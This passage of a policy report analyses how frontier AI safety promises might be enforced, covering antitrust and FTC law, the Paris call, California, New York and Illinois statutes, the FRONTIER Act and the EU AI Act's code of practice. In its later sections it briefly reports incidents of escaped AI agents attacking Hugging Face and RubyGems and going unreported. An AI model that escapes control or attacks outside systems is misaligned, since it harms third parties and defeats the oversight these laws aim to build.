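In practice the clause gives the companies a little legal protection. The Justice Department answers to the president, so its lawyers are unlikely to prosecute companies merely for holding meetings that he endorsed. The clause also gives rivals an innocent explanation for regular contact. The accord makes every company responsible for "its own technology", which fits separate safety programmes better than a joint slowdown.

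None of this binds a court, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act and a president cannot suspend a statute by signing a statement. Officials' tacit approval did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. Courts sometimes infer an antitrust exemption when Congress has put an agency in charge of the same conduct. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust suit against investment banks because the Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised how they sold new shares, and the suit could have disrupted that supervision. Congress has given no agency a comparable role over the accord's meetings.

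Private plaintiffs also get their right to sue from Congress and do not need the Justice Department's permission. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal antitrust law, and most can also use their own state's antitrust law, which the president does not administer. A later administration could also take a different view. The general time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors in 2030 could still charge companies over an illegal agreement made in 2026.

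The meetings could even help the subscribers if the companies agreed only on how to test whether an agent can escape, because the minutes would then record ordinary standard-setting. But if the companies adopted a "best practice" of waiting 60 days before using a new model in their research, the minutes would contain the specific agreement on pace that the executives' public statements in September appear to lack. What the companies discuss therefore matters much more than who signed the accord. They would still need one of the statutory clearances for dependable protection.

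### Enforcing the promises as claims to consumers

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, but consumer-protection law might still make parts of it enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's policy statement of 1983, a deception case has three elements:

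- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- The commission judges this from the viewpoint of consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a consumer lost money.

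The Federal Trade Commission has used its power over deceptive practices to enforce voluntary promises before. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched the social network Buzz. It also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor framework, a voluntary privacy code negotiated by the U.S. government and the European Commission. Google settled under an order requiring independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had violated the order, partly by misrepresenting its compliance with an advertising industry code.

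The accord's signatories made their promises partly to win the trust of "customers and the public". Zuckerberg wrote that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The commission could cite both statements as evidence that the promises were material.

The case would be strong against a company that told customers an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, but weak against a company that hired a lenient auditor, because that company would have told the truth. A promise of "robust" controls is also too vague to disprove easily. The four measures have no deadlines, so a company without an auditor could reply that it was still looking for one. To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the commission would have to show that it was misleading when the company made it, or that the company kept repeating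 it after it had stopped being true.

The Federal Trade Commission's usual remedy for a first deception is an order to stop. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the commission's practice of going straight to federal court to recover consumers' money under its power to seek injunctions. The commission can still seek compensation by a slower route, in which it must first obtain a final order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that violates an existing order faces civil penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019.

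A company may therefore lose almost nothing by its first breach. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a firm that raced once and then obeyed an order to stop would keep its gain of 2. An order could still be valuable, because it could make a voluntary audit compulsory for that company.

Deception law also requires companies only to be honest about safety, so it doesn't stop them from promising less. A company can publicly withdraw a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, or make no promise at all. The threat of enforcement could even lead companies to make vaguer promises. The law would be most useful for enforcing the accord's plainest terms, such as commitments to have an auditor or a board committee.

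Consumers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so the commission would have to decide to act. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer-protection laws, and in many states consumers can too. Some cases could therefore go ahead even if federal officials were reluctant to embarrass the president by challenging his project.

### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The companies that signed were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists four non-profit signatories, including SaferAI, which had scored the companies' safety frameworks.

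Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but Trump had told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call, and no Chinese developer signed either.

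Britain and Japan, which both have government institutes that test AI models, joined the discussions but are not on the list of signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, however, names Japan as an endorser. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

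ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the promises. On testing, governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to test their models. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository.

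This goes further than the accord, whose audit reports go to company boards. Common formats would let outsiders compare different developers' models and notice if a developer never contributed. But somebody has to decide which results are too sensitive to share, and a developer could use that exception to withhold its worst ones.

The signatories promised to strengthen early alerts and the reporting of serious incidents, including loss of control. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. The signatories will also study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. Twenty countries had asked for more in September, when they urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states once models crossed capability thresholds.

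Developers promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their models. BetaKit describes this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but setting up a mechanism doesn't settle when to use it. Stanciuc notes that the call contains no shared risk limits. Without them, two companies could see the same dangerous behaviour, one could shut its model down while the other kept its model running, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

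The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the promises and no penalties for breaking them, according to Libnanews. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

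The governments' one promise that could eventually create a penalty was to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, also records a consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". That is firmer than the accord's suggestion that codification may make sense.

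### What a government adds without a law

A president's signature attracts attention, which makes an open breach more embarrassing. However, the 2023 commitments also had a president's backing, and the companies left public evidence of keeping only about half of them. Most of the publicity comes on the day of signing, but a company is more likely to neglect an audit months later, when few people are watching.

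Governments have been more useful as convenors. Macron gathered about 50 participants, and the White House obtained signatures from Meta and Nvidia. A private invitation from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have achieved this, but the terms may have been weaker as a result. Each document also lacks the signatures of important developers that signed the other.

Both texts give outsiders a record for judging the companies. A researcher could ask each accord signatory for the names of its auditor and board committee members, and score the answers much as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier promises. The Paris repository would provide better evidence because it would contain test results as well as proof that a committee exists. Its value depends on whether developers supply the results and someone keeps them comparable.

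The accord is more likely than the Paris call to give a false impression of oversight. It carries the president's name, but under its four measures no official receives a report, inspects a company or decides whether a safeguard is adequate. Voters who believe the government is already supervising the companies may see less need for a law. The Paris call at least acknowledges that regulation is still missing.

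A government can make such promises enforceable without a new statute by writing them into contracts, as California did with car makers in 2020. The U.S. government could buy AI services only from developers that supply an independent auditor's report on specified controls. A company that knowingly lied about the audit to get paid would risk triple damages under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The accord would then carry a penalty from the first breach, but only for developers that want to sell to the government.

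## State laws and federal bills in the United States

Government purchasing rules apply only to developers that sell to the government. California, New York and Illinois have written some of the companies' safety promises into statutes that bind large developers whether or not they agree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, and much of the debate there was about federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

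### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than any of the state laws that followed. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

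Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also singled out large models but did not ban risky releases. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban like SB 1047's and fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the rest close to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

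| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
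| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Similar disclosures, incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027, with the audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside AI auditors | State designation of qualified verifiers and a registry of auditors | Under SB 813, loss of designation | Signed 9 September 2026, with SB 813's criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

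### What the statutes copy and what they add

Most of what the three states require began as voluntary practice. The companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and at the White House to test their models, protect the weights and describe what each model could do. In a June 2025 newspaper essay, reported in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei gave a reason for making such practices law. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed how they managed risks, but that their incentive to do so might weaken as models grew more powerful.

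Under the statutes, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, and one that has a serious incident must report it to the state within days. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It requires large developers to give the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders could not otherwise see. These summaries could make hidden racing easier to detect.

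Under SB 53, a developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause as it did in February 2026. The Illinois audit has the same limitation. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass.

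The fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation involving a model that used $100 million of computing power, and more for a costlier model, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The present fines would not deter a company that expected to get a month ahead of its rivals, though they may embarrass it, and a public finding that it broke the law could help people who sue it.

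### How SB 813 divides the work

An audit requirement needs competent auditors, and SB 813 is California's attempt to identify them. An earlier version would have created a state commission on AI safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), assigns the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

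The agency decides which firms qualify as "independent verification organizations" and must publish criteria covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. It can suspend or end a firm's status for misrepresentation, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

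The private verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods for assessing models when it applies. It then carries out the assessments and reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The state reviews the verifier but not the models. This suits a government with few AI specialists, but it means that no public official decides how much risk is acceptable.

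Developers do not have to hire a verifier. Those that do may pay market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, which gives developers some reason to seek one.

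Illinois could add to demand, because large developers there will need an auditor in 2028 and might choose one that California has approved. CIO Dive reports that California's companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the two laws do part of the auditor certification that the planned Standards Authority intends to do, with a public agency in charge of the registry.

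### What the companies did

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for substantial changes to SB 1047. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. Legislators accepted some of its requests, and in August the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill that month, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also objected, while Elon Musk supported it.

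The positions moved closer together over the next two years. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It still preferred a federal law, but said powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August, it had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing.

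By 2026 both companies supported Illinois's SB 315 and were helping to negotiate it. In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acted. The journalist Rebecca Kern gave a less flattering explanation in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She said a federal law modelled on New York's and Illinois's would meet less resistance because the companies had already helped to shape the requirements.

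AI firms' influence did not always weaken the laws. RAISE originally required an audit, but NYU Stern reports that this requirement was dropped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Illinois, however, adopted its audit requirement despite opposition from a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophic harms. That protection would probably have been worth far more to the company than an audit would cost.

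The industry is more sharply divided in its political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The fund planned to spend many millions on advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote RAISE and was running for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

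Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of its lobbying concerns ordinary business, including at least $90,000 spent in California to lobby for policies that favour data centres. The totals alone are therefore a poor measure of how hard the company pushes for restraint.

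### The federal bills

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax bill. Amodei had opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from acting and created no national policy. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed.

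The Trump administration then acted without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

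In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal safety duties on large developers and, in exchange, barred the states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues for repairing the draft.

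The two sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico first reported on 16 October. The coverage thresholds below for Anthropic's draft come from the company's June 2026 framework, which the draft puts into legal form.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
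| Who is covered | Every developer of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for large and very large developers | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department, required for very large developers, reporting at least every six months | Registered with the Commerce Department, reviewing each covered developer regularly |
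| Grounds for a halt | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from weapons assistance, unsupervised crimes or loss of control | The same figures, where the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who can order it | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
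| State laws | No new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects |

The FRONTIER Act would go beyond the state laws by having evaluators judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Evaluators would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for violating most duties and up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

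Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage could pass this test if it were expected to produce $30 billion of benefits, because the expected damage is $20 billion. Its developer and customers would receive much of the benefit, while the public would bear most of the risk.

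The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Few firms would accept the work if a single mistake could ruin them. But the protection would remove the financial stake that makes an insurer careful, leaving the risk of losing their licence as evaluators' main incentive to be careful.

Anthropic's draft is weaker in one important respect, because officials would need a judge's permission to stop a model. The company has a particular reason to want this requirement, because it had to disable two models in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would also prohibit any other agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An open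 procedure with published grounds would be fairer than improvised intervention, and developers would know what to avoid. However, requiring a judge's permission would delay officials when a dangerous model is already spreading.

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, two years after it opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules instead. The call can be read as consistent with that opposition, since the company had always said that Congress should act. In December it was still a general policy position, which commits the company to less than support for particular terms would.

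None of the federal proposals was close to becoming law by then. The FRONTIER Act had been in committee since 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft, and no member was reported to have introduced it. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

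Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed what a new bill might contain. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also replace the bill's ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws survive and federal law overrides weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Somebody would have to decide which laws are stronger, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but a less thorough audit than federal law.

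*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. It gives the Democratic majorities as at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those are enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill would therefore need Republican support and probably President Trump's signature. His administration has consistently sought to override state laws, so the preemption that Trahan has weakened may be the part most likely to persuade him to sign.

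### Testing the theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules, or their enforcement, to serve the firms they are meant to govern. The economist George Stigler argued in the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A government can give an industry things it cannot easily get for itself, such as subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and fixed prices. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and money.

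Industries tend to win because their gains are concentrated, while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 330 million people $2 each. The public loses $660 million and the companies gain only $500 million. Yet each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying, while no citizen would spend an afternoon opposing the rule. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed more directly with railways.

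The size thresholds in frontier AI law are evidence against the kind of capture by leading developers that Stigler emphasised, in which rules make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A start-up below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, and a frontier developer with little revenue has only the lighter ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state rules especially burden smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of AI law in general, but it is a poor argument for displacing frontier laws whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

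The thresholds exempt some companies that could be dangerous. A laboratory that trains a frontier model, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would escape the main duties in all three states because it has no revenue. It would also not count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. Anthropic's draft would cover it because spending alone is enough. But a company that earned $100 million and spent $400 million on AI each year would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act and exempt under Anthropic's draft, so neither version consistently favours the biggest companies.

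The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. Officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers achieve a given capability with less computing power. If such improvements made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. The ban on lowering thresholds would protect small developers from future regulation but somewhat reduce safety, and it too is hard to describe as a barrier to entry.

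The stronger evidence of capture is what the texts leave out. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53, and in the RAISE Act that the legislature passed but not in the version that took effect. New York also reduced its fines and dropped its audit requirement. Each change reduced the burden on the largest developers, and several followed negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Other explanations are possible, because governors also worry about jobs and about losing companies to other states. A legislature can also give way without being captured when the industry is the only well-funded participant in a technical negotiation.

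Preemption benefits large companies more directly, since the displaced laws would bind them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, so immediate preemption could leave them with fewer duties than they have now. Anthropic wrote in June that the states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft fits that principle only if the draft is strong. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

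Critics also objected to the narrow trigger in Anthropic's draft. Mother Jones pointed out that officials could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. The draft's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage are the same as those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic did not invent them. They are defensible in a law about catastrophes, because ordinary criminal and liability law can deal with smaller harms. The requirement that harm be "imminent" is a more serious problem. The escaped OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials could have halted the model only by showing that something much worse was about to happen, and the best evidence for that would have been inside the company.

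These texts therefore give little support to the complaint that safety laws protect established AI companies from competition, which critics also made about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Developers have been more successful at limiting their own obligations than at getting stricter rules imposed on others. That is more damaging to a company that says it wants mutual restraint than evidence of protection from competition would be. It suggests comparing the terms a company asks legislators to remove with those it asks them to add.

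### Disclosure, safeguards and pace

None of the state laws in force limits the pace of development. A developer in California can train the most capable model it can afford, use it to build the next one and release both, as long as the developer publishes and follows its framework and makes the required reports. SB 1047 could have delayed the release of a particular model, but it would not have limited how quickly capability could grow.

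The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a pause. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding of danger. But each order would rest on findings about a particular developer's model. If Heron, the imaginary model in the pausing scheme, failed a test, an order against company A would not stop B and C from working on similar models. The Secretary would have to make a separate case against each of them, and might have little evidence until their models failed a test.

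A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would slow releases more regularly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or face steep daily fines. Because the rule would apply to all such developers, no company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. Developers could still race internally while they waited, using an unreleased model to improve the next one.

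Trahan's revision would address that internal race only by adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Officials and evaluators might then learn how much of its development work a company had handed to its models. Any later limit on the pace of that work would require measuring this share.

The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed on 30 November would be one such limit. The reported terms of the bill his company had been circulating since at least October include testing, disclosure, evaluation and a court-ordered halt, but no waiting period. Adding one would not require a new kind of institution, because the evaluators in either federal proposal could examine a company's records to see when it began using a model in its research. The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act would make an early start expensive.

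## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

By December 2026, the European Union had been able to enforce its rules for frontier models for four months, while Congress was still debating its own. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main working example of AI co-regulation. The Act sets duties for AI developers, and a separate, voluntary code of practice describes how to carry them out.

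### Duties in the statute and methods in the code

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to companies that put such a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

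Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The statute leaves details to the code, such as how much testing is enough and how much risk is acceptable. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants in industry, universities and civil society.

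The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code is a stopgap until European technical standards are ready.

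### From risk identification to incident reporting

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its main steps are:

1. The company writes a safety framework that includes the levels of risk it will accept. It gives this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It identifies the risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
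3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outsiders normally have to test the model too.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, it must reduce them before it continues to develop, sell or use the model.
5. It adds safeguards against misuse and secures the model's weights.
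6. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release. It does not have to wait for approval.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The fourth step resembles the Seoul promise of 2024, except that a company now has to justify its decision to a regulator. The step appears to apply regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and withdrew its own unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Signing the code is compatible with that withdrawal only because each company defines acceptable risk for itself.

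### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite expressing reservations about the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

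Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code may gain less than it hopes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in November that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside testers. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not say that outsiders must carry them out; that detail comes from the code. If the Commission reads the code's terms into the statute, Meta will face much the same expectations as the companies that signed, though it could still ask a court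 to decide whether the Commission had gone too far.

### The Commission's powers and their use

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) describes four main powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
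| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall its model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. That is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation, but it might not deter a company that thought the Commission was unlikely to notice. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

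Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding. Binding commitments could solve the problem that companies can rewrite their own safety policies whenever they like.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

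The questions soon became more specific after incidents involving escaped agents. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed.

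Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some incidents from the press, which limits what large fines can achieve. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. When Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared in September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on one attack by its agents on the software site RubyGems. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

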